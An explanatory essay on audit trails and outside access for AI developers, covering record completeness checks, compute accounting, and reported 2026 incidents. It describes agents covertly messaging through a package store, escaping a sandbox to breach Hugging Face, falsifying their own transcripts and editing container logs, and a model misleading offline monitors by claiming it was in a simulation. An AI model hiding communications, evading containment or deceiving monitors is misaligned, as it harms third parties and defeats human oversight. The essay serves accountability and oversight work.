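The evaluation lead signed a statement that the record includes all 21 runs of the biology test her team started. The investigator can open each entry, check its hash and reproduce some of the answers without finding anything wrong. These checks would not reveal a 22nd run if the team had left it out of the log.

Auditors check accounts in two directions. In vouching, an auditor picks an entry in the books, such as a sale, and asks for evidence that it is real, such as the delivery note. In tracing, the auditor starts from the delivery notes and looks for each one in the books. Vouching can expose invented entries, but tracing is needed to find missing ones. To trace the February tests, the investigator would get a list of every job the developer's computers ran that month, pick out the jobs that loaded step 184,000, and look for each one in the audit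 trail.

An omission is harder to detect than an alteration because it leaves no inconsistency in the log. A test that nobody logged never had a hash, so checking the log against its anchors can't reveal that the test is missing. Investigators therefore need a second record of the same activity, preferably one that other people kept for their own purposes.

### Second records of the same work

A frontier developer and its suppliers produce many such records in the ordinary course of business.

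| Source | What a reviewer can trace from it | Who holds it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips | Each job, with its start, end, owner and number of chips | Developer | Work on machines outside the scheduler |
| Cloud invoices | Chip-hours the developer paid for | Developer and cloud provider | Chips the developer owns; what the chips did |
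| Electricity bills | Total energy use | Developer and utility | What the chips did; any small job |
| Chip inventories and purchase records | How many chips the developer could have used | Developer and suppliers | Rented chips |
| Access logs for model parameters | Each time a program loaded or copied a checkpoint | Developer's security team | Use of a copy that someone made earlier |
| Release system | Each version that went into service | Developer | Changes that engineers made by hand |
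| Staff | Tests, warnings and decisions that no machine recorded | The people themselves | Whatever they forgot or are afraid to mention |

Invoices and bills are the hardest of these to falsify, because another company has a copy, but they contain little detail. The scheduler's list is detailed but easier to falsify, because the developer's own engineers run the scheduler. A reviewer can use both by adding up the chip-hours in the scheduler's list and comparing the total with the invoices before looking for individual jobs in the audit trail.

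For safety tests, the access log for the model's parameters is probably more useful than either, since nobody can test a model without loading it. The developer recorded its plan for the biology test at 09:10 on 2 February and stated that nobody had tested that checkpoint. Suppose the access log shows that a test server loaded the checkpoint, step 184,000, on the evening of 30 January. An engineer may have been checking that the file was intact, or the team may have seen a score before it wrote the plan. The investigator couldn't tell which from the log alone, but she would know whom to ask.

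A developer can also prevent some omissions. Its release system can block any version that lacks a signed approval in the log, and its scheduler can block any job that has no log entry. Engineers will still need an override for emergencies, and a hurried team may start using it for ordinary work, so a reviewer should count its uses. A single scheduled job can also contain a lot of unlogged work. For example, an engineer could start a job called "agent workload" and run forty tests inside it.

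Interviews help most when the answers lead to other records. Asking an engineer what she did in the first week of February gives the reviewer more to look up than asking whether the log is complete, which is easy to answer with a yes. A whistleblower may be the only source for a warning that a manager gave by phone, or for a test on a machine outside the cluster. Because one person's account can be wrong, a reviewer would use it to decide which machine records to search.

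### Accounting for computing power

For large training runs, a reviewer can compare the work the chips could have done with the work in the log. Suppose the developer has 100,000 chips, each averaging 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. Over 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, they could perform:

100,000 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations

The training runs, tests and customer traffic in the audit trail add up to 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That leaves about 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, or 23%, unaccounted for, which is enough for a substantial training run.

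The gap could exist even if nobody hid a run. The calculation depends on the assumed speed of the chips, and if they averaged 3.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, nothing is missing. The reviewer can check the speed against engineers' measurements from the logged runs. Some chips may also have been broken or waiting for work, which would reduce the electricity bill. Suppose a working chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, and an idle one draws 0.5. If all 100,000 chips worked all month, the bill would be for about 101 gigawatt-hours. If 23,000 of them were idle all month, it would be for about 86 gigawatt-hours.

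A bill near 101 would rule out idleness on that scale, but it would not rule out slow chips or unlogged customer traffic. Repeating the calculation every month helps. A gap that stays near 23% probably comes from a wrong assumption, but a jump from 5% to 23% needs an explanation.

This kind of accounting can't detect small jobs. A common estimate is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Fine-tuning a model with one trillion parameters on 100 million tokens, which could be enough to remove its refusals, would therefore take about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, or 0.0006% of the month's total. The entire biology test would take less than a millionth of the total, so an electricity bill would not reveal that a safety test was missing.

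### Sampling jobs and chips

A reviewer who has the scheduler's list can trace a random sample of jobs instead of all of them. If 1% of the jobs are missing from the audit trail, a sample of 300 will include at least one missing job about 95% of the time, by the same formula as for forged training segments. Sampling is a good test for careless record-keeping but a poor way to find one hidden run, because if a single job out of 100,000 is missing, a sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including it.

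The reviewer can improve her chances of finding a large hidden run by picking jobs in proportion to the computing power they used. A hidden run that used 23% of the total would turn up in a sample of ten jobs 93% of the time. But this method would be even less likely than a plain random sample to pick the fine-tuning job above. A sensible reviewer would use both methods, then check every job that loaded a checkpoint under a safety review.

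All of this assumes that the scheduler's list is complete. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed getting a second record from the chips. Firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory, in a form that an inspector could retrieve later. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove how it had produced those weights. Governments would track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could build up a large stock without inspectors knowing.

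If an inspector finds a snapshot that matches no recorded run, she has found a gap in the records. Suppose a hidden run used 23,000 of the 100,000 chips, and each of those 23,000 saved at least one snapshot during the run. If the inspector checked 20 chips at random, she would have a 99.5% chance of picking at least one that took part. For a run on 1,000 chips, she would have to check about 300 for a 95% chance.

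The proposal depends on firmware that the chips' owner can't tamper with. It also relies on proof-of-learning, which matches a snapshot to a run by re-running parts of the training. Fang and colleagues found this method easier to fool than its designers had hoped.

Later proposals rely less on the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into chips, two attach separate monitoring devices, and three depend on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. Baker, Kulp and colleagues acknowledged that many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested under pressure. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues designed their network devices to check a run that the developer has declared. Traffic that matches no declared run would also suggest that the developer had left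 one out, though somebody would still have to find every data centre and install the devices.

### What OpenAI had logged before the Hugging Face break-in

The incidents of 2026 had more to do with records that nobody had read or understood than with missing records. The most serious involved ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability that OpenAI ran in an environment without direct internet access. Agents found that they could leave each other messages in Artifactory, a store of software packages that they all used, and they later reached the internet through it. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

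| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run posts the first message |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory. Around this time, an internal team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as a message board, and advise that the test needn't stop |
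| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have had administrator access. They take the service offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume, with a rebuilt service |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |

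Hugging Face had begun to reconstruct the attack before OpenAI made the connection. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a timeline built from more than 17,000 recorded events before the company knew which model was responsible.

The two companies made the link by comparing independent records. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

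On 27 June, OpenAI had enough in its records to know that agents were communicating in a way nobody had intended. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't appreciate the significance of the message board. People can detect a problem from a complete log only if they read it, and reading it doesn't help much if they can't get the test stopped.

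OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of models' reasoning. Staff who receive a severe alert should now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The company estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for.

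People outside OpenAI had to wait for much of this information. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, listed questions that were still unanswered publicly in July, including how long detection had taken and whether similar incidents had happened before. OpenAI's report answered both in late August, five weeks after the first disclosure.

Outsiders' records can also reveal incidents that the developer hasn't reported. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes how, in May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded the public registry for Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report the incident to the EU's AI Office. A reviewer could use the registry's logs to trace such packages back to the developer's audit trail.

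### What Anthropic found in stored transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to look through its own hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began on 23 July and reviewed 141,006 stored runs in which a model could have had internet access. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations after a misconfiguration left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed the break-in.

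Anthropic had used AI agents to search for the relevant transcripts, but they missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January, whose transcript had been in storage for about seven months.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude read those and found the same four incidents again, and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding the known cases again is a reasonable test of the search, but its designers knew what those cases looked like, so the result is weaker evidence that the search would catch unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

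Transcripts can also mislead the automated monitors that review them. In one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic tested its new offline monitors on the transcript, they missed the incident because they too accepted the model's reasoning. The company's live monitors, which block actions as they happen, did catch this kind of behaviour.

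Anthropic could find these incidents only because it had kept the transcripts. If it had deleted them after 90 days, the transcript of the January run would have been gone by the time anyone looked. Keeping them also allowed the company to correct itself. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. In September, after studying the transcripts more closely, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way.

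### Testing whether the evidence is complete

The investigation at OpenAI checked whether the records were complete. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company's offices and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board during the test, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

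OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators suspected that much was missing. They had a copy of the message board, which served as a second record, so they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. The transcripts covered only a minority of the activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis on a larger scale and estimated the share at roughly 30%.

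The company then supplied about 1,200 more transcripts, some of them duplicates, which it had found with a simple search for the board's address. With the larger set, the investigators located the exact action behind 93 of 100 sampled messages. Given the sample size, the share among all messages could reasonably lie between 86% and 97%. For six of the other seven sampled messages, they could identify the likely agent but not the action, often because the transcript ended too early or the agent's container (its isolated workspace) had been reset.

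This test measures completeness only against the message board. An agent that read the board without posting, or that shared files through an outside website, could be missing from the records without affecting the result. Wijk and colleagues found some communication elsewhere but judged it to be a small minority.

The investigators learned only from the fuller set that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. A transcript could show an agent running one command while its computer ran another. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained such false entries, all of them small and obvious tests of the technique. OpenAI's report, however, states that none of the tampering OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two reports may be describing different logs, or OpenAI may not have found the cases that the outside investigators did.

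Agents also edited the log files inside their own containers. This did not affect the transcripts, because OpenAI recorded them separately. That is good evidence for keeping logging software out of an agent's reach.

The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them. They also could not question the unreleased research model that had led the attack. OpenAI said the model was unavailable even to its own researchers. According to The Decoder, METR's requirements for a thorough investigation include the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data. At OpenAI, the investigators received transcripts and spoke with nine researchers, but the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour originated in training.

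Investigators with less access to an AI system have less evidence to work with. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) points out that the evidence available after an incident depends on who collects it. A company that uses someone else's model can collect prompts, tool calls and its own logs, but not the model. A regulator starts with the reported outputs and whatever the company hands over. In the hospital case, the investigator could therefore ask the hospital group for its logs first and use them to check whether what the developer sends her is complete.

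The evidence was also hard to analyse. Some transcripts ran to many millions of tokens, and the investigators used about $400,000 worth of AI to analyse them. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made errors that they took some time to notice, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Commercial models refused to analyse Hugging Face's logs because the logs contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face used an open model on its own computers.

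### The SAFE proposal

In August 2026 a group of technology companies proposed a shared procedure for such incidents. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat among the contributors to the draft, which is open for public comment. Organisations would report incidents and near misses confidentially, and the group would use the reports to write advice for everyone.

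Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists the proposal's main terms. Members would preserve prompts, records of agents' actions, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials. They would tell affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. A preliminary public report would follow within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90. Members would have to report an incident even if the model believed it was in a simulation, as happened in Anthropic's cases.

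The proposal would help an investigator compare records from several companies, which is how OpenAI and Hugging Face found their connection. But the duty to preserve evidence begins when somebody recognises an incident. Nobody recognised Anthropic's January incident until August, so a developer also needs to keep ordinary transcripts long enough to search them later. LawAI recommends that California require developers to preserve evidence of an incident for five years and to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that a company can't avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them.

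The newsletter TinyFish objects that SAFE offers no legal protection. US pilots can report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the law gives them some immunity from penalties. Under SAFE's draft, regulators and injured parties keep their legal rights, so a company's preserved evidence could be used against it in court. This gives a company a reason to interpret "incident" narrowly. But full immunity would be hard to defend when the harm falls on an outsider such as Hugging Face. A compromise would protect the report and leave the underlying logs open to a court.

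SAFE's nine categories of evidence influence which records companies keep, so SAFE would need to revise the list as agents find new ways to act. TinyFish overstates this influence when it also argues that the categories determine which incidents institutions will recognize. Hugging Face detected the July attack from its own logs, without anything from OpenAI. It is unclear how many developers will take part, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that the proposal's prospects were uncertain in both government and the AI community.

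### Conversations off the record

People can avoid an audit trail by making a decision in a phone call or in messages that delete themselves. US securities firms must keep their business communications, so financial regulators have been able to penalise firms for missing messages without knowing what the messages contained. In December 2021 JPMorgan's securities business agreed to pay $200 million after staff, including managers who should have enforced the rule, discussed business on WhatsApp and personal e-mail. In September 2022 a group of other large financial firms agreed to pay about $1.8 billion for similar failures.

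An AI developer could require staff to move any discussion of a safety decision to a channel whose messages the company keeps, and to log any decision they make by phone the same day. To find missing records, a reviewer could pick some calls from staff calendars in the week before a release, ask each participant separately what they decided, and compare their answers with the log.

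## Who may read the records

A reviewer needs the company's permission to read the scheduler's job list, the board minutes, the transcripts of the biology test and the staff calendars from which she picks calls. Staff wrote most of these records for colleagues, and some of the records would help a rival, a hacker or an opposing lawyer. Someone therefore has to decide who may read each record and what readers may repeat.

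### What each reader needs and could leak

| Reader | What they need | What they could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors | Nearly everything, including drafts and the names of people who objected | Little that other staff couldn't leak already, but managers may learn who talked to them |
| Board | Risk acceptances, dissent, the auditors' findings | Launch plans, for instance to other companies a director advises |
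| Outside auditors | The company's rules, and enough records to test whether staff followed them | One client's methods to another client |
| Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's | Training records, checkpoints, conversations with staff | Training methods and the abilities of unreleased models |
| Regulators | Records of an incident, quickly and in full | Anything a hacker steals from a government system or a public-records request brings out |
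| Courts | Documents relevant to a claim | Any exhibit the judge doesn't seal |
| Public | The main conclusions, who decided, whether anyone objected | Whatever the company publishes reaches rivals and attackers too |

The December 2025 paper on internal audit functions sorts a company's information into four kinds: structural, procedural, operational and technical. In the hospital case, they might look like this.

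| Kind | Example | Main danger in a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | The chart that lets Ruth Hallam approve releases | Slight |
| Procedural | The rule that a risk acceptance lapses when the standing instructions change | Slight, apart from security procedures |
| Operational | Hallam's risk acceptance, the objection to it, the log of calls to customers | Lawsuits, and retaliation against the objector |
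| Technical | Model weights, training methods, raw transcripts | Theft by rivals, misuse of hazardous answers |

The investigator can answer most of her questions from operational records and one technical document, test report 61. She needs the model itself only if she doubts the report and wants to repeat the test. A researcher trying to find out why the agent learned to switch off monitors would need the scoring rules from training, which are much more valuable to a rival, but not the name of the person who objected. It therefore makes sense to base access on the question being investigated instead of giving each reader a fixed rank.

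### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) grades audits by how much confidence they can justify. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, also led the 2020 paper that proposed audit trails for AI. The four grades, called AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), differ in the access auditors have and in how far they rely on the company's word. The last column of the table applies the levels to the hospital case.

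| Level | Access | What the investigator would still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit of particular systems, with some non-public information, much of it selected by the company | That test report 61 is accurate, and that no other test went worse |
| AAL-2 | More internal documents and interviews, covering the company's practices as well as its models | That staff mentioned every record that matters |
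| AAL-3 | Deeper and longer access, so that auditors can check the main claims against original records | That senior staff aren't working together to deceive the auditors |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification, designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors | That the verification tools work |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. AAL-4 would depend on tools such as proofs of training, which nobody has yet built at frontier scale. An anchored audit trail would help even at the lower levels, because auditors could at least confirm that nobody had rewritten the records later.

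### Reports the company sends to government

An auditor may never ask about a hazard she hasn't heard of. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), by Noam Kolt, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, proposes that developers report safety-critical information without being asked. They would report to government, other developers and independent experts, tailoring the content to each recipient.

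If the developer in the hospital case had reported in February that its agent sometimes switched off monitoring programs, a government office might have learned how often this happened, which model was involved and what safeguards were planned. Other developers might have received a warning without the company's name, and outside experts might have received the design of the test. The health regulator could then have warned hospitals before June.

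A company that writes its own reports to a government can choose a word like "rarely" where a number would alarm people. The government therefore also needs the right to compare some of the reports with the underlying records.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In 2026 outsiders began to test how such access works. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

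METR had started work at Anthropic about a month earlier, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The table draws on *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

| Item | Terms and access |
|---|---|
| Dates | 12 August to 29 October 2026 |
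| METR staff | The equivalent of about two and a half people working full time |
| Interviews | About 15, with Anthropic staff |
| Payment | None, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis |
| What METR saw | Benchmark scores for unreleased models, training measurements, computing power, headcount, staff surveys and data on AI use |
| What METR didn't get | Unrestricted access to internal systems, or the unreleased models themselves, which it didn't ask for |
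| Control | METR decided its methods and conclusions; Anthropic could decline requests and redact any non-public information |

METR also saw forecasts for a future model, according to a passage of its report quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Brinsa singles out simpler evidence, the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees. METR could use those dates to place models the company never released on the same timeline as public ones. An audit trail with an entry for each model's first internal use would routinely supply this information.

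Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. A factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. They also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that the company had used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld items included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

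Despite the redactions, readers can partly check one of METR's two main conclusions, the doubling, because METR published its analysis of Anthropic's combined benchmark score. The score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable assumptions. Readers have to accept the other conclusion, the 80% figure, largely on METR's word. As Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the public version omits METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration.

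The cause matters because Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra, who works at METR but hadn't seen the unredacted report, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. In an amended stock-market filing on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

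Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is serious, since rivals would want to know how a company doubled its pace, and spreading those details could make the whole industry less safe. But Anthropic alone decided which details could accelerate rivals. A regulator or a second evaluator could have read the removed passages and reported whether the reason held for each.

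Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all. He also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would give legislators the evidence without giving it to rivals, if the committee kept it secret.

According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check partway through METR's inquiry. The check would have examined how the company divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' abilities. METR had not yet reached any conclusion, so nobody can say what the check would have found. A redaction, by contrast, leaves a visible gap in a finished analysis.

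### The August risk report in two versions

METR could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. The report discussed how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and Brinsa presents the wording from both versions.

| Source | How much faster AI made the research |
|---|---|
| Public version | Significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
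| Private version | Central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low; "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
| METR's calculation from figures in the private version | One leading indicator implied 1.97 |

The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but also with a factor of 1.3, and many readers probably imagined something in between. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), published that month, reported only that the company didn't yet believe its work was going twice as fast. Readers of the public version couldn't have learned that the estimate was within a few per cent of the factor in the company's threshold, or that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher.

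In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR also suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In May, METR (2026), an outside reader, pointed out a different kind of problem in the February report. The report relied partly on a small survey of staff about how they used the model, and Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this partly on tests done after the report and thought the report's own evidence was inadequate. It published its original review alongside a second one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended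 the original. This let readers see what Anthropic had first written, which they couldn't have done if METR had only updated its review.

### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Anthropic's pledge on 12 September by promising the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

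| Evaluator | First assessment | Access to training records and models |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of interventions in training, test results, flagged behaviour |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, including failures that existing monitors missed | Checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records for that run |
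| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs by studying the model's internal workings | The model's internals, which Goodfire analyses with its own platform |
| Transluce | Part of the first phase, which focuses on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use | Depends on the assessment, under OpenAI's general terms |

Under those general terms, evaluators get some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, which can include source code and monitoring systems. METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring and found new weaknesses, and METR has since reached a preliminary agreement to test it again.

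Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include a list of questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not request them merely because a finding is unfavourable.

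A special rule in the agreement bars Apollo from publishing information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that and explain how the lack of confirmation limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for two days in October. If the monitor's logs show the gap, Apollo can publish the finding. If no log exists and OpenAI won't confirm the engineer's account, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm it. The rule protects the company from an employee's mistaken memory, and staff may talk more freely if they know their remarks won't go straight into a report. But it also keeps employees' warnings out of the report when no log supports them and the company won't confirm them. A good audit trail would make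 the rule less important, because evaluators could use the records to confirm more of what employees tell them.

### Comparing the arrangements with the pledges

By the end of November, neither company had fully delivered what its chief executive had promised in September, though they fell short in different areas.

| Promise | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Employee-like access | Announced for a METR team on 15 October | Some of the resources that researchers use, chosen for each assessment |
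| Ongoing presence | Six METR staff with company equipment and workspace | Four months for Apollo; one training run in METR's first phase |
| Checks of safety commitments | METR reviewed risk reports, but the company dropped the check of computing power | The first phase concentrates on models and safeguards |
| Assessment of training | METR saw training measurements but didn't test unreleased models | METR can test checkpoints and read transcripts from the largest run |

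Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the METR team's access two weeks before the assessment of research speed ended, which makes the assessment only a partial test of the new arrangement. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that METR may publish its conclusions without a veto. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

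Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements don't meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. He notes that OpenAI described the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, a set of pledges that AI companies signed, and didn't mention Altman's promise of 12 September. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable and that others criticised the limits on access. OpenAI calls this the first phase, and Apollo calls its own part a pilot.

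The critics are right that access to "some of the same" resources differs from an employee's access. An employee can follow a suspicion from one training run into another, while METR's first assessment is limited to the run covered by the agreement. If the most worrying behaviour began in an earlier, smaller run, METR might see its effects but not its origin.

The terms on training records, however, are better than those of the Hugging Face investigation, which left out how the agents' behaviour arose in training. METR can now study training transcripts and run experiments on checkpoints. OpenAI's agreement is narrower than METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic, but that assessment lacked this access.

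### Whether the evaluators are independent

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic, even with better access, because it is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she audits would normally have to step aside, and according to Gyges, METR would probably fail that standard. One member of the team for the assessment at Anthropic had been discussing a job with the company, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

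METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although it accepts access and free use of models. In August it announced about $71 million in commitments from funders, so it doesn't depend on an AI company's fees. Its reviews have also publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence. But in both the February and the August case, METR agreed with the company that the risk was low. That may well be correct, but because Anthropic redacted so much in November, outsiders can't easily tell whether METR's judgement was sound or was swayed by sympathy for the company.

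The objection about staffing is harder to answer. A single question took the equivalent of two and a half people eleven weeks, and Amodei's pledge covers safety commitments, incidents and training. METR can hire with its new funding, but most of the people who understand frontier training best work for the companies or used to.

Gyges makes its strongest argument about authority. A bank supervisor has legal powers, and a bank can't end the supervision because it dislikes a finding. METR can publish what its agreement allows and leave if the terms become unacceptable. It acknowledged in its November report that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator in that position may be honest in every report and still be selective about which disputes it raises. Audit access under Illinois law and the White House accord's pledge to work with outside auditors or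 evaluators matter partly for this reason.

Gyges goes too far in suggesting the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight. Without the arrangement, the public would not have learned how the private August report differed from the published one. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that the company remains responsible for its models' safety, and that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

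Evaluators' commercial ties to developers are a more familiar problem. Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm that also helps businesses adopt AI, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would prefer pooled industry money or government funding. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so to Mowshowitz its work looks much like a contract. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused.

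*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes doubts about both the science of evaluation and the field's independence. The two are connected because readers have to rely less on who paid for a test if others can repeat it. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made a similar point about METR's new access when she stressed expertise and repeatable tests.

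### Reading rooms

A developer can let readers examine a record without letting them keep a copy. In US patent lawsuits, experts commonly inspect the opposing party's source code on a secure computer with no internet connection and take away only limited notes or printouts. An AI developer could let readers inspect its training records in the same way.

The records are hard to review because they are so long. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs about 50 hours for a transcript of one million tokens, and some agents' transcripts are much longer. Evaluators would therefore need computing power and AI tools inside the room. If the developer supplies the tools, its own model helps determine which evidence the evaluators see. Evaluators should be able to bring another company's model or an open one, and check a sample of its output by hand.

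People who use a reading room also remember what they read, and their employer becomes a target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. To limit the damage from a leak, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

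### Sealed deposits

The investigator may not need a record until months after someone created it. A developer could encrypt a copy when the record is created and leave it with an outside organisation, under written conditions for opening it, such as a serious injury or a court order. With such a copy, the health regulator could have opened the June transcripts even if the developer had deleted its own copy or refused to cooperate.

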